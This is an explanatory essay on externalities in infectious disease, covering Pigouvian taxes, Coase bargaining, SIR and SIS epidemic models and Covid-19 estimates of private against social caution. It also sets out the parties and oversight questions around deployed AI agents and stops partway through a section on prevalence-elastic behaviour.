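# Infection Externalities and AI Agents: When Shared Risk Calls for Outside Regulation

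## What are externalities, corrective taxes and AI agents?

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make the choice and that prices do not reflect. Infectious disease is a standard example. A person who skips a vaccination saves some trouble and runs a higher risk of falling ill, but also becomes more likely to infect other people and is not charged for that added risk. Sadique (2006), in *Individual freedom versus collective responsibility*, calls immunisation a classic conflict between private and collective gains, in which free choice often leaves too few people vaccinated. Governments respond with subsidies and with outside regulation, meaning any rule, charge or duty imposed by someone other than the parties making the choice.

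AI agents raise a similar question. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little supervision of each step. The company using an agent decides how carefully to secure and monitor it, but a careless decision can also harm strangers. Whether this is similar enough to infection to justify the same kinds of intervention depends on why intervention was reasonable for infection, which requires some economics and a little epidemiology to explain.

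### Private cost, social cost and the corrective tax

The private cost of a choice is the cost to the person choosing. The social cost is the cost to everyone, including that person. Most decisions depend on the marginal version of each, which is the cost of one more unit, such as one more ton of steel or one more car journey.

Most modern analysis of the gap between the two goes back to *The Economics of Welfare*, by the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. In his cases, someone provides a service to a paying customer and incidentally harms third parties, who have no practical way to claim compensation. For example, a landowner keeps game and the rabbits overrun the next farm, or motor cars wear out roads that the public pays for. The seller and customer cannot fix this by rewriting their contract, because the people harmed are not party to it. Pigou observed that the state could, if it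 chose, discourage such activities with taxes and encourage beneficial ones with bounties (now called subsidies).

Later economists turned the suggestion into a formula. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, measured at the socially best level of the activity, or as LibreTexts' *Pigouvian Taxes* puts it, at the socially efficient quantity:

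tax per unit = marginal social cost − marginal private cost, both at the best level

An exercise in *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's free textbook, describes a robot factory whose noise keeps nearby nurses awake. Robots sell for $340 each. The factory's marginal private cost starts at $100 and rises by $2 with each robot, so it makes 120 robots, the point where marginal private cost equals the price. The noise gets worse as output grows, so the 80th robot costs the nurses $80 in lost sleep and the 120th costs them $120. Adding the nurses' loss to the factory's own cost brings the marginal social cost to $340 at 80 robots, and each robot after that costs the factory and the nurses together more than it sells for.

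At 80 robots the private cost is $260 and the social cost $340, so the tax is $80 per robot. With the tax, the 80th robot costs the factory $340, and it stops there. The phrase "at the best level" matters in the definition. An inspector who measured the harm at the factory's untaxed output would find $120 per robot, and a tax of $120 would reduce production to 60, losing 20 robots that were worth their full cost, including the noise. Even with the right tax, the nurses still lose some sleep, and the $6,400 in revenue goes to the government, not the nurses.

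### Coase's objection

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that economists in Pigou's tradition had misdescribed the problem because harm of this sort is reciprocal. Protecting a factory's neighbours harms the factory, so the task is to avoid the more serious harm. Coase argued that if the two sides can bargain at no cost, they will do this themselves and the tax is unnecessary.

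His main illustration is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops each year. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns at least $3 more than its other costs, so the herd ends up the same size.

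The noisy factory works the same way. Cutting output from 120 robots to 80 costs the factory $1,600 in profit and saves the nurses $4,000 worth of sleep, so any payment from the nurses between those sums leaves both sides better off. If the nurses instead have a legal right to quiet, the factory must pay them for permission to make its 80 robots. On the same figures, they would want at least $3,200, and the factory could pay up to $12,800. Output is the same in both cases, but the nurses end up with much more money when they hold the right, so the choice of who holds it still matters a great deal for fairness.

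Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free very unrealistic. People have to discover whom to deal with, make contact, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. CORE Econ adds that bargaining requires clear initial legal rights, few enough parties (or someone trusted to speak for each side), knowledge of who suffers and by how much, a court able to enforce the deal, and enough money on the side that has to pay. These requirements were not met when the chemical company DuPont used the compound PFOA to make Teflon in West Virginia. The chemical got into water that local farmers and residents used. For many years only the company knew anything about its effects, and no law settled whether DuPont had a right to use it or the neighbours a right to water free of it, so nobody could have opened a negotiation. In 2017 DuPont paid $671 million to settle more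 than 3,550 lawsuits, while denying any wrongdoing.

Infection looks at least as hard to bargain over. A commuter with a cough cannot sign contracts with everyone in the carriage, let alone everyone they later meet.

### How infection spreads in the standard models

Epidemic models divide a population into groups and track how people move between them. *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19* (McAdams, 2020) surveys several such models, two of which recur throughout the economics of infection. In both, S is the share of people who are susceptible and I is the share who are infected. The transmission rate β (beta) governs how fast infected people pass the disease on, and γ (gamma) is the rate at which they recover.

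In the SIR model, people go from susceptible to infected to recovered, and recovery brings lasting immunity. The infected share changes over time according to

dI/dt = βSI − γI

The first term is new infections, which require both an infected person and someone who can catch the disease. The second is recoveries. As the epidemic continues, S shrinks, and new infections eventually fall below recoveries.

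In the SIS model, recovery brings no immunity, and people go straight back to being susceptible. Everyone who is not infected can catch the disease, so S is simply 1 − I:

dI/dt = β(1 − I)I − γI

Measles roughly follows the SIR pattern, and gonorrhoea the SIS pattern. Computers can follow either. If an owner removes a virus from a machine but leaves the security hole open, the machine is susceptible again. If the owner also patches the hole, the machine becomes immune to that virus.

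The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes. (It is unrelated to the R in SIR, which stands for "recovered".) An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. R falls as immunity builds up, so epidemiologists write R₀ for its value at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune. R₀ equals β/γ, which is the rate of passing the disease on, β, multiplied by the average length of an infection, 1/γ.

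Herd immunity follows from this. Take a disease with a starting R of 3. Once two in three people are immune, each case infects one other person on average instead of three, and the outbreak stops growing. In general, the immune share has to reach 1 − 1/R, with R at its starting value, which is about 67 percent for R = 3. After an outbreak crosses this threshold, people keep catching the disease in dwindling numbers, though some never do. If R starts at 3 and nobody changes their behaviour, the SIR equations give a final total of about 94 percent infected, far more than the 67 percent who would have needed to be immunised in advance to prevent the outbreak.

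In the SIS model, the same expression, 1 − 1/R, is the share of the population infected once the infection level settles, so a disease with R = 3 keeps two-thirds of people infected indefinitely.

Neither model, in its basic form, includes people's decisions. But β combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting is to transmit the disease, and people have some control over both. McAdams recounts that, from the 1990s, economists working on HIV argued that the transmission rate should depend on people's choices. In a model where it does, one person's caution changes the risk to others, which is an externality.

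### AI agents and the parties behind them

There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). But the parts of an agent are fairly standard. A language model plans the steps of a task, written instructions set its role and limits, and a memory stores information from earlier work. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for example by changing a database or making a payment. These tools are the main difference between an agent and a chatbot.

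IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. The people who set up an agent choose both. Supervision can range from a human approving every action to the agent working alone, after which somebody may audit the record. Close supervision takes time, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. People also have to choose how much to supervise an agent with limited knowledge of it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that machine learning routinely leaves a system's goals opaque, so people who build an agent to pursue one objective cannot be sure it is doing so.

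The user gives an AI agent its task, the deployer is the person or organisation that set the agent to work, and the developer is the organisation that trained its underlying model. If a hotel group puts a booking agent on its website, using a model from an AI laboratory, the guest is the user, the hotel group is the deployer and the laboratory is the developer. These roles can overlap. For example, a programmer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop is both user and deployer.

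Real chains are often longer. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish the company that trains the model from the one that builds an agent around it, and they add the cloud platform on which the agent runs. To keep the agent's powers narrow, its builder should limit permissions to the current task, the deployer should decide which actions need new approval, and the platform should supply an isolated environment. When the agent is open-source software, its builder cannot control where it runs, so more of the responsibility falls on the deployer. IMDA warns that involving so many parties can diffuse accountability.

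### Five conditions for outside intervention

Harm to third parties is not enough to justify outside regulation. An argument for regulation that accounts for both Pigou and Coase holds only if five conditions are met.

1. A marginal harm falls on outsiders. One more unit of the activity, or one less unit of care, has to leave somebody else worse off. In *Sturges v Bridgman*, an English case that Coase discusses, a confectioner ran noisy machinery for years without any legal wrong to his neighbour, a doctor. The trouble began when the doctor built a consulting room beside the confectioner's kitchen. Until then there was nothing for a tax or a court to correct.

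2. The outsiders cannot cheaply bargain or contract over the harm. Large numbers, strangers and hidden effects all make bargaining expensive. AI agents might eventually make it cheaper: Hadfield and Koh expect them to cut the costs of ordinary transactions substantially, by comparing prices and shopping on people's behalf. It is a long step from there to striking deals over harms that the victims do not yet know about.

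3. Pressure on the chooser would reduce the harm. The chooser must control something that affects the risk, and other people's reactions must not cancel the improvement. Sadique gives an example of reactions doing part of that: compulsory vaccination for some people makes a disease rarer, which weakens everyone else's reason to get vaccinated. A charge on a deployer would likewise achieve little if the deployer had no way to make the agent safer, short of switching it off.

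4. Someone can measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, and trace it to a party able to pay. Pigou cites Britain's petrol duty, which helped to pay for the roads. Nobody metered the damage each car did, but petrol burned was a rough guide to it. With agents, tracing may be the harder half. Casper and Mindermann list among the hazards consequential actions that nobody can trace, and note that where several agents work together it can be especially unclear which one acted, or on whose authority. Taxes depend on this condition more heavily than rules do, since a town can cap the height of buildings without putting a price on each storey.

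5. The gain exceeds the cost of intervening. Bargaining may fail and regulation may still do worse. Coase stressed that administration is expensive, that officials are fallible and under political pressure, and that general rules catch cases they do not fit, so the best response to a harm is sometimes to leave it alone. He thought regulation most likely to help where a harm such as smoke affects a large number of people, because private deals are then so costly to arrange. Where exactly the line should fall he did not claim to know; that, he wrote, would have to come from detailed study of how markets, firms and governments had actually handled such harms.

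## Why do people guard themselves against infection more than they guard others?

A healthy person who stays at home during an epidemic lowers her own chance of falling ill, but an infected person who stays at home protects only the people he would have met. Bethune and Korinek (2020), in *Covid-19 Infection Externalities*, built this difference into the SIS model, in which people who recover can catch the disease again, and compared what self-interested people do with what would be best for everyone.

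### What self-interested people choose

Each person in the model picks an activity level between 0 (complete isolation) and 1 (normal life). Activity means socialising and any work or shopping that requires physical contact. If a is the activity of susceptible people and b is the activity of infected people, the transmission rate is β₀ab, where β₀ is the rate when everybody lives normally. Halving either group's activity therefore halves the number of new infections.

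People enjoy activity, with diminishing returns. The marginal value of activity, u′, is the extra enjoyment from a little more of it. It is high for someone in near isolation and falls to zero at an activity level of 1. Each person takes the state of the epidemic as given, since one person among millions cannot noticeably change it.

A susceptible person's chance of infection in a given week is β₀abI, where I is the infected share of the population. A little more activity raises that chance at the rate β₀bI. If V is the cost of an infection to the person who catches it, she adds activity until

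u′(a) = V × β₀bI

The left side is her benefit from slightly more activity, and the right side is the expected harm to her from the added risk of illness. As more people become infected, the right side grows and she goes out less. In a version of the model with lasting immunity, which Bethune and Korinek fitted to Covid-19, susceptible people cut their activity to 65 percent of normal when 1 percent of the population is infected, and to 25 percent of normal when 5 percent is infected.

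For an infected person the condition is much shorter:

u′(b) = 0

An infected person cannot catch the disease he already has, and in the model he recovers at the same rate whether he stays in bed or goes to a party. Since nothing he does changes his own prospects, he sets b at 1 and lives normally.

### What a planner would choose

The usual benchmark in this literature is a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who sets everyone's activity so as to make total welfare as high as possible. The planner's conditions are

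u′(a) = W × β₀bI

u′(b) = W × β₀a(1 − I)

where W is the cost of one more infection to society as a whole. The condition for susceptible people has the same form as before, with W in place of V. The condition for infected people is no longer zero. It depends on 1 − I, the share of the population they could still infect.

Bethune and Korinek set β₀ at about 0.83 a week. With an average illness of three weeks, that gives a starting R of 2.5. Suppose 1 percent of people are infected and everyone lives normally. A susceptible person then has about a 0.83 percent chance of infection each week, while an infected person causes about 0.82 new infections a week, roughly 99 times the susceptible person's risk. The planner therefore concentrates on infected people while they are rare, and relaxes the restrictions on them as the disease spreads and fewer people are left to infect.

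The gap between V and W comes from two further equations, which track how each cost builds up over time. Here r is the rate at which people discount the future, γ is the recovery rate, c(I) is the misery of being ill, and β is short for β₀ab:

rV = u(a) − u(b) + c(I) − βIV − γV + dV/dt

rW = u(a) − u(b) + c(I) + I·c′(I) + β(1 − I)W − βIW − γW + dW/dt

Most of the terms appear in both equations. An infected person suffers the illness and has a different level of activity from a healthy one, but he no longer risks catching the disease (βI) and may soon recover (γ). The planner's equation has two extra terms. The first, I·c′(I), is the harm that one more patient does to existing patients by crowding the hospitals. The second, β(1 − I)W, is the harm from the infections he passes on. Both are positive, so for any given pattern of behaviour W is larger than V.

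This means susceptible people make a mistake too, from society's point of view. They correctly weigh their own risk of infection but leave out the harm they would do to others after catching the disease.

The planner does not necessarily want healthy people to be more careful than they already are. Each infection does more harm than they think, which is a reason for more care, but they also have less to fear once infected people stay at home. In the Covid-19 version, the second effect is much stronger. The planner cuts the activity of infected people to nearly zero and lets susceptible people live almost normally. Without a planner, healthy people cut back their own activity to avoid infected people who are going about as usual.

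Self-interest still prevents many infections. With R at 2.5 and no change in behaviour, the SIS model settles with 60 percent of people infected. When people protect themselves, it settles at around 20 percent in Bethune and Korinek's main simulation, while the planner eradicates the disease. Bethune and Korinek also simulated a mild disease, comparable to a common cold. Self-interested people take few precautions against it, and about 60 percent stay infected. The planner eradicates this disease only if fewer than about 16 percent of people have it initially. Above that level, the burden of eradication outweighs the benefit, and the planner accepts an infection rate slightly below the one people would reach by themselves.

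The corrective (Pigouvian) taxes follow from the same conditions. The tax on an infected person's activity would be W × β₀a(1 − I), the entire harm, because he bears none of it. The tax on a susceptible person's activity would be (W − V) × β₀bI, only the part of the harm that she overlooks. Bethune and Korinek offer these formulas mainly as a way to understand the externality, and do not suggest that a government should try to tax infected people for going out.

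### Do infected people really carry on as normal?

The condition u′(b) = 0 describes someone who knows he is infected, feels well enough to go out and cares about nobody else. Plank, Sushames and colleagues (2025), in *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, derive the same condition but instead assume that infectious people stay as cautious as susceptible ones until they recover. They do so partly because many people pass on a disease before they have symptoms, or without ever having any, and so don't know to behave differently. People with symptoms may also be too ill to go out, or may follow public advice and social norms. And people are probably more willing to make a sacrifice for others when they know they are infectious and the sacrifice lasts a few days, though Plank and colleagues call this reason more speculative.

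In Plank and colleagues' main model, people don't adjust their behaviour to their own infection status, but the externality remains. Self-interested people reduce their activity less than a planner would, and end up with a higher combined cost of illness and restrictions. This holds for five of the six combinations of contagiousness and severity that the paper plots. The exception is when R starts at 3 and an infection costs only 2,000 New Zealand dollars, in which case neither the planner nor the self-interested population cuts back at all. Small reductions in contact barely change how many people catch such a contagious disease, and large reductions cost more than the illness they prevent. So people can be harming each other even when no restriction on activity is worth imposing.

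### A dinner for ten guests

A small example shows the difference between knowing and not knowing. A host is deciding whether to give a dinner for ten guests. An infected person at the table has a 5 percent chance of infecting each healthy person there. An infection costs whoever catches it $80,000, roughly Bethune and Korinek's estimate of the private cost of Covid-19 in the United States, including a small chance of death.

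Suppose first that the host knows he is infected and the guests are healthy. On average he will infect half a guest, so the dinner imposes an expected cost of $40,000 on other people. His own infection cost is zero. If he is selfish and the evening is worth $100 to him, he goes ahead.

Now suppose that nobody knows who is infected, and each person has a 1 percent chance of it. The host faces ten guests, each with a 1 percent chance of being infected and, if so, a 5 percent chance of infecting him. His own risk is therefore about 0.5 percent, or $400. There is also a 1 percent chance that he is the infected one, in which case he infects half a guest on average. That is another 0.5 percent of an infection, or $400, and he ignores it. He sees half the cost of his own presence. (The exact figure is $396 on each side, since the disease can only pass to someone who does not already have it.)

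One objection is that the guests can look after themselves. Each of the eleven people at the table faces an expected infection cost of about $400 and can weigh it before coming. These add up to $4,400, the full expected cost of infections at the dinner. Everyone has taken their own share into account, so there may seem to be no externality.

But each person's decision should depend on how much his coming adds to the total. If one person stays away, he saves himself $400 and, by lowering the risk to the other ten, saves them $40 each, or another $400. The cost of the dinner falls by $800, twice what he counted. Each person weighs the pleasure of coming against $400 when he should weigh it against $800, so too many people come. Friends, unlike strangers on a train, could fix this with an easy agreement, such as taking a test beforehand.

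### When the factor of two holds

The doubling is a general result for contacts of this kind. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* (Iwamoto, 2021) explains it with an example. If one person cuts her outings by 10 percent, her contacts fall by 10 percent. If everyone does so, she also meets fewer people each time she goes out, and her contacts fall to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent of normal. For small reductions, the benefit to society is twice the benefit a person sees for herself. Bethune and Korinek find the same factor when they assume that nobody can tell who is infected, so everyone has to choose the same activity level. For any given cost of infection, their planner counts twice the infection risk that individuals do. The planner also puts a higher cost on each infection.

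The factor depends on how contacts grow with activity. In *Static and dynamic inefficiencies in an optimizing model of epidemics*, Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2023) write m(x) for the number of contacts each person has when everyone's activity is x. An individual treats the number of contacts per outing as fixed, so she uses the average, m(x)/x. The planner uses m′(x), the contacts added when everyone goes out a little more. If contacts grow with the square of activity, as at the dinner, the average is x and m′(x) is 2x, which gives the factor of two. If contacts grow in proportion to activity, the two are equal and this part of the externality disappears.

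A chess club is an example of the proportional case. Each visitor plays one game against a random opponent, however many people turn up. An extra member who is as likely to be infected as the rest doesn't change anyone else's risk that evening, because the others still play only one game each. Crowded shops and buses are more like the dinner. Many real settings probably lie in between, so two is a convenient benchmark rather than a fixed value.

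Even at the chess club an externality remains, because a member who catches the disease tonight can pass it on next week. *The Mechanics of Individually- and Socially-Optimal Decisions during an Epidemic* (Vandenbroucke, 2021) separates the two effects in a model where people without symptoms do not know whether they are infected. The static effect is that one person's contacts change the chance that other people's meetings today are with someone infectious. The dynamic effect is that fewer infections today leave fewer infectious people later. In the paper's equations, the static effect is zero at the start of an outbreak, when nobody has yet recovered, so the planner's extra caution then comes entirely from the dynamic effect. In its numerical example, infectious people without symptoms peak at 24 percent of the population when individuals decide for themselves and at 3 percent under the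 planner. About 95 percent of people eventually catch the disease under the planner, compared with 99.5 percent when individuals decide, so in that example early caution does far more to slow the epidemic than to prevent infections.

### What onward infections add

The dinner figures include only infections at the dinner, but a guest who catches the disease there may infect a colleague, who may infect someone else. Suppose each case leads to half a further case on average. One infection at the dinner then produces 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 infections in total, including itself. The host who knows he is infected therefore imposes costs of $80,000 instead of $40,000. The host who does not know still counts only $400, a quarter of the full cost of his presence, which is now $1,600.

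This sum works only when R is below 1. In a growing outbreak, the chain continues until no one is left to infect or someone intervenes, and many people in it would have caught the disease from someone else anyway. Economists therefore calculate W from a full model of the epidemic. For Covid-19, Bethune and Korinek estimate that W is more than three times V.

Where recovery brings immunity, unlike in the SIS model, an infection also has some benefit for others. Iwamoto divides the social effect of one more infection into four parts. People take into account their own loss from being infected, but they ignore the other three: the extra strain on hospitals, the further infections, and the benefit to others when a recovered person can no longer spread the disease. That benefit matters most when infection is widespread. Garibaldi and colleagues find that, for a sufficiently harmful disease with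 no vaccine in prospect, it can outweigh the harm from further infections at the height of the epidemic. People then shield themselves more than is good for society, because everyone tries to be still uninfected when the outbreak ends. If a vaccine is likely to arrive soon, the benefit shrinks, and the planner again wants more caution than people choose.

### Self-protecting and other-protecting measures

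Besides staying at home, people can reduce transmission with masks, vaccines and medicines, some of which protect one side of a contact more than the other. *The advantage of self-protecting interventions in mitigating epidemic circulation* (Pastor-Satorras and Castellano, 2022) compares two pure types of measure. A self-protecting measure lowers the adopter's risk of infection but does not stop an infected adopter from passing the disease on. A mask with an exhalation valve comes close to this type. An other-protecting measure lowers the risk the adopter poses to others but does not protect the adopter. Cloth masks and cough suppressants lean towards this second type.

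Their model gives a simple formula for what an adopter gains. Let p be the share of non-adopters who eventually catch the disease, and let α be the fraction of the ordinary risk per contact that still reaches an adopter. The share of adopters who catch it is

1 − (1 − p)^α

If 60 percent of non-adopters catch the disease, a self-protecting measure that blocks 80 percent of transmission (α = 0.2) lowers an adopter's risk to about 17 percent. An other-protecting measure leaves α at 1, so the adopter's risk is still 60 percent, however well the measure protects other people.

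Pastor-Satorras and Castellano find that self-protecting measures do more for the community than unselfish ones, contrary to what one might guess. When the same share of people adopt measures of equal efficacy, the self-protecting ones produce a smaller outbreak with a lower peak.

Self-protecting and other-protecting measures slow the early spread of a disease equally well. A disease has to enter a person and then leave to spread further, so blocking four in five transmissions on the way in has the same early effect as blocking four in five on the way out. The two types differ later, most clearly when they work perfectly. Suppose half the population adopts a perfect measure against a disease with a starting R of 3. With either type, only non-adopters can both catch the disease and pass it on, so it spreads as if R were 1.5. By the study's equations, about 58 percent of non-adopters eventually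 catch it. If the measure is self-protecting, no adopters catch it, so the total is 29 percent of the population. If it is other-protecting, adopters infect nobody but catch the disease as often as anyone else, so the total is 58 percent.

Imperfect measures work in a similar way. With self-protecting measures, unprotected people tend to catch the disease first, so those still healthy are increasingly people who are hard to infect, and the outbreak declines sooner. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano checked this by letting people adopt the measure separately for each contact, such as wearing a mask with one friend but not another. This left no consistently protected group, and the two types of measure gave identical results.

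They also simulated Covid-19 on a network of about 214,000 people in Portland, Oregon, drawn from mobile phone data, with half the people adopting a measure.

| Measure | Ever infected | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 23.8% |
| Other-protecting | 51.0% | 18.0% |
| Self-protecting | 48.7% | 16.6% |
| Protecting both sides | 40.6% | 13.0% |

The advantage is much smaller here than in the perfect case. It amounts to about 15,000 fewer infections when scaled up to the whole city of about 650,000 people. Protecting both sides helps much more than switching from one type to the other.

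Other-protecting measures are better than self-protecting ones at preventing an outbreak. If a single infected person arrives in a community, a self-protecting measure he has adopted does nothing to contain him, but an other-protecting one may end the chain of infection at once. *The Role of Masks in Mitigating Viral Spread on Networks* (Tian, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) found the same division in a separate model, where masks that filter outgoing breath did most to prevent an epidemic from emerging and masks that filter incoming air did most to shrink one that was already large.

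These results address a different question from Bethune and Korinek's, so the two need not conflict. Bethune and Korinek's planner puts nearly all the burden on infected people because it knows who they are and can restrict a small group for a short time. In the mask models, people adopt a measure at random, whether or not they are infected, so most of those who take a measure to protect others have no infection to pass on. If tests are cheap and accurate, the case for acting on the infected is strong. If they are not, protecting the healthy looks more useful than its reputation as selfish suggests.

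Pastor-Satorras and Castellano use their result to question the World Health Organization's advice against valved masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the bans on them by several large US airlines. Their criticism has some force for the period after the virus had spread widely, but it is weaker for places with few cases, where preventing an outbreak was still possible.

They also argue that people are more likely to adopt self-protecting measures without being told to. This is a conjecture, since their model fixes the number of adopters in advance, but the incentives support it. Someone who wears an other-protecting mask puts up with the discomfort and gains nothing directly, however many others wear one. Self-protection benefits the person who adopts it, but it also benefits others. In the example with perfect measures, adoption by half the population cuts the infection rate among everyone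 else from 94 percent to 58 percent. A selfish person deciding whether to adopt ignores that benefit to others.

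## How large is the gap between private caution and what society needs?

Some economists measure the gap by comparing what one more infection costs the person who catches it with what it costs society. Others add up the cost of a whole epidemic, in illness and lost activity, and calculate how much of it a planner could save. Estimates for Covid-19 range from about 5 percent to a factor of seven, partly because they measure different things.

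### The cost of one more infection

Bethune and Korinek estimate that when 1 percent of Americans are infected, one more case costs the infected person about $80,000 and society about $286,000. Most of the private cost is the risk of death. To value that risk, they start from US government guidance on the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. This gives $10.3 million for a 40-year-old. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years left, so the average loss of life comes to about $50,000 per infection. Crowded hospitals add to that.

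The extra $206,000 includes both harm to strangers and the cost of isolating infected people, because the social figure assumes the planner isolates them. The ratio of social to private cost depends on how careful people are. When Bethune and Korinek cut the cost of the disease by 88 percent, healthy people took fewer precautions, and the ratio rose from three and a half to almost six.

If nobody can tell who is infected, the social cost roughly doubles, to $576,000, because containing even a small outbreak then means restricting everybody. (The paper's abstract gives $586,000, but its introduction, results and conclusion all give $576,000.) National output falls by only 0.5 percent at first if a planner can single out the infected, compared with 17 percent if the planner cannot, though in that case it recovers to within 5 percent of normal after 13 weeks. When people know their own status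 and are left to themselves, output falls by 8 percent at first and is still 5 percent below normal almost two years later.

In the same model, a vaccination is worth $26,000 to the person who gets it and $430,000 to society if nobody is immune yet and people make their own choices. But if a planner is already eradicating the disease by isolating infected people, a vaccination is worth only $40 to society. The size of the externality therefore depends on what everyone else is doing as well as on the disease.

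### Measuring altruism in Germany

The $80,000 figure relies on a value of life taken from transport policy. In *The social cost of contacts*, Quaas, Meya and colleagues (2021) instead inferred the private cost from people's behaviour, since the more a person gives up to avoid a given risk, the worse she must expect an infection to be. Between 20 and 27 March 2020, they asked 3,501 people in Germany how far they had reduced their physical contacts (encounters closer than two metres) compared with the same week a year earlier. On average, people had cut their contacts to 25 percent of normal.

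Some of that sacrifice was for other people. Survey respondents divided 100 points among three reasons for their precautions. On average, they gave 52 points to protecting themselves and their households, 30 to protecting family and close friends, and 18 to protecting others. Quaas and colleagues treated the 52 points as the selfish share of the motive and calculated that people would have kept 33 percent of their normal contacts if nothing else had mattered to them.

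The best level of contact for society was far lower, at 2 to 5 percent of normal. Young men, for example, would have kept 40 percent of their normal contacts if they had cared only about themselves. They actually kept 29 percent, and the best level was about 3 percent. Altruism closed 29 percent of the gap between the self-interested level and the best level for young men, and between 29 and 32 percent for the other groups.

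In the model, people put a weight of only 8 to 12 percent on the full social cost of an infection, as opposed to their own cost. That is less generous than giving 48 points out of 100 to other people suggests. Even this small weight changes behaviour noticeably, because the social cost is so much larger than the private one.

People may overstate their altruism when explaining their behavior, in which case it mattered less than their answers suggest. Germany also announced a ban on most gatherings halfway through the survey, but respondents gave similar reasons before and after the announcement, and contacts were already falling before it.

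Quaas and colleagues find that an infection costs society about twice what it costs the individual at the infection level where selfish people would settle, and over five times as much at the lower level a planner would choose. The gap in behaviour is also widest when few people are infected, because people then have little selfish reason to be careful.

In the model, selfish people eventually stop the epidemic from growing by settling at about a third of their normal contacts, which keeps R at 1. The planner also ends up at about a third, but first cuts contacts almost to nothing until fewer than one person in 100,000 is infected. About 20 times as many people die in the selfish population, even though holding a small epidemic steady takes no more effort than holding a large one steady.

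### The cost of a whole epidemic

*Contact rate epidemic control of COVID-19* (Elie, Hubert and Turinici, 2020) gives the smallest estimate of the gap. Its model is a mean-field game, in which the population is so large that no single person can affect the epidemic. Each person chooses how much to reduce their contacts each day. In the model's arbitrary units, halving one's contacts costs 1 per day and catching the disease costs 300. The average cost per person would be about 240 if nobody took any care. It is 211.33 when people decide for themselves and 200.25, about 5 percent less, when a planner decides for everyone.

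Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2021), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, find a much larger saving. They estimate the expected cost of Covid-19 in the United States at $12,700 per person if people are left to themselves and $8,100 under the best policy, a reduction of 36 percent.

| Study | What it measures | Self-interest | Society or planner | What the planner achieves |
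|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and Korinek, infected people identifiable | Cost of one more infection | $80,000 | $286,000 | Eradication |
| Bethune and Korinek, infected people hidden | Cost of one more infection | $80,000 (status known) | $576,000 | Eradication |
| Quaas and colleagues | Cost of one more infection, relative to private cost | 1 | About 2 to over 5 | Very few infections |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Cost of the epidemic per person | $12,700 | $8,100 | Fewer deaths, long-lasting distancing |
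| Elie and colleagues | Cost of the epidemic per person, arbitrary units | 211.33 | 200.25 | 55% infected instead of about 60% |

The first three rows give the cost of one extra case, while the last two give the total cost, including that of the planner's own restrictions. The gap can be large in the first measure but small in the second if preventing infections is expensive.

In Elie and colleagues' model, R starts at 2, so the outbreak stops growing only when half the population is immune. Holding it back for all 360 days would mean halving everyone's contacts, at a cost of 360 per person, which is more than the cost of catching the disease. No vaccine arrives, so at least half the population gets infected whatever the planner does. Those infections account for about 150 of the total cost, both when individuals choose their own precautions and when the planner chooses for them. The remaining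 cost is 61 when individuals choose and 50 under the planner, who therefore removes about 18 percent of the avoidable cost.

Bethune and Korinek treat caution as much less burdensome relative to illness than Elie and colleagues do. They assume that halving one's activity costs about $58 a week and an infection costs $80,000, so an infection is as bad as 26 years of halved activity. In Elie and colleagues' model, an infection is as bad as 300 days of halved contacts. Bethune and Korinek's planner can also eradicate the disease at little economic cost when infected people can be identified. Their model has no travellers to bring the disease back, which probably makes eradication look easier than it was.

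The timing of a vaccine matters too. In Quaas and colleagues' model, life returns to normal after 72 weeks, so an infection delayed until then never happens. The best policy that Farboodi and colleagues describe likewise keeps distancing in place for a long time or until someone finds a treatment. Without a vaccine or treatment, delay mostly changes when people fall ill.

The low estimate is therefore reasonable for a disease that nobody can stop and that is not much worse than the precautions against it. Covid-19 was more serious, and vaccines arrived within a year, so the higher estimates are probably more accurate for 2020.

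### How much does fear do by itself?

All these models assume that people become more careful as a disease spreads. Philipson (1999), in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, calls this behaviour prevalence-elastic. Prevalence is the share of people infected, and elasticity is how much precautions increase as prevalence rises. In a basic epidemic model, a healthy person's risk always rises with the number of infected people. If behaviour is elastic enough, her risk can instead fall, because her added precautions more than offset the extra danger.

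Prevalence-elastic behaviour limits an epidemic, but it also makes the disease hard to eradicate. Once the disease is rare enough, people decide that a vaccine isn't worth the money or trouble. As children are born without immunity, the number of susceptible people grows and the disease returns. Philipson shows that this happens at any price above zero, whether one company or many sell the vaccine.

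He also reviews evidence that people behave this way. In 1984, when AIDS was still rare, Americans aged 25 to 27 used condoms at similar rates across the country. By 1990, 19 percent of those in the states with the most AIDS had used one in the past month, compared with 12 percent in the states with the least. Married people, who faced little additional risk, did not respond to the spread of AIDS. During a measles outbreak between 1989 and 1991, parents vaccinated their children sooner in states with more cases, and the number of cases affected the timing more than any other factor in the study.

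Covid-19 allowed a larger test. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May 2020. Places with stay-at-home orders had far fewer visits, but people there also tended to have more reason to fear the virus. A simple comparison would suggest that the orders cut visits by about half.

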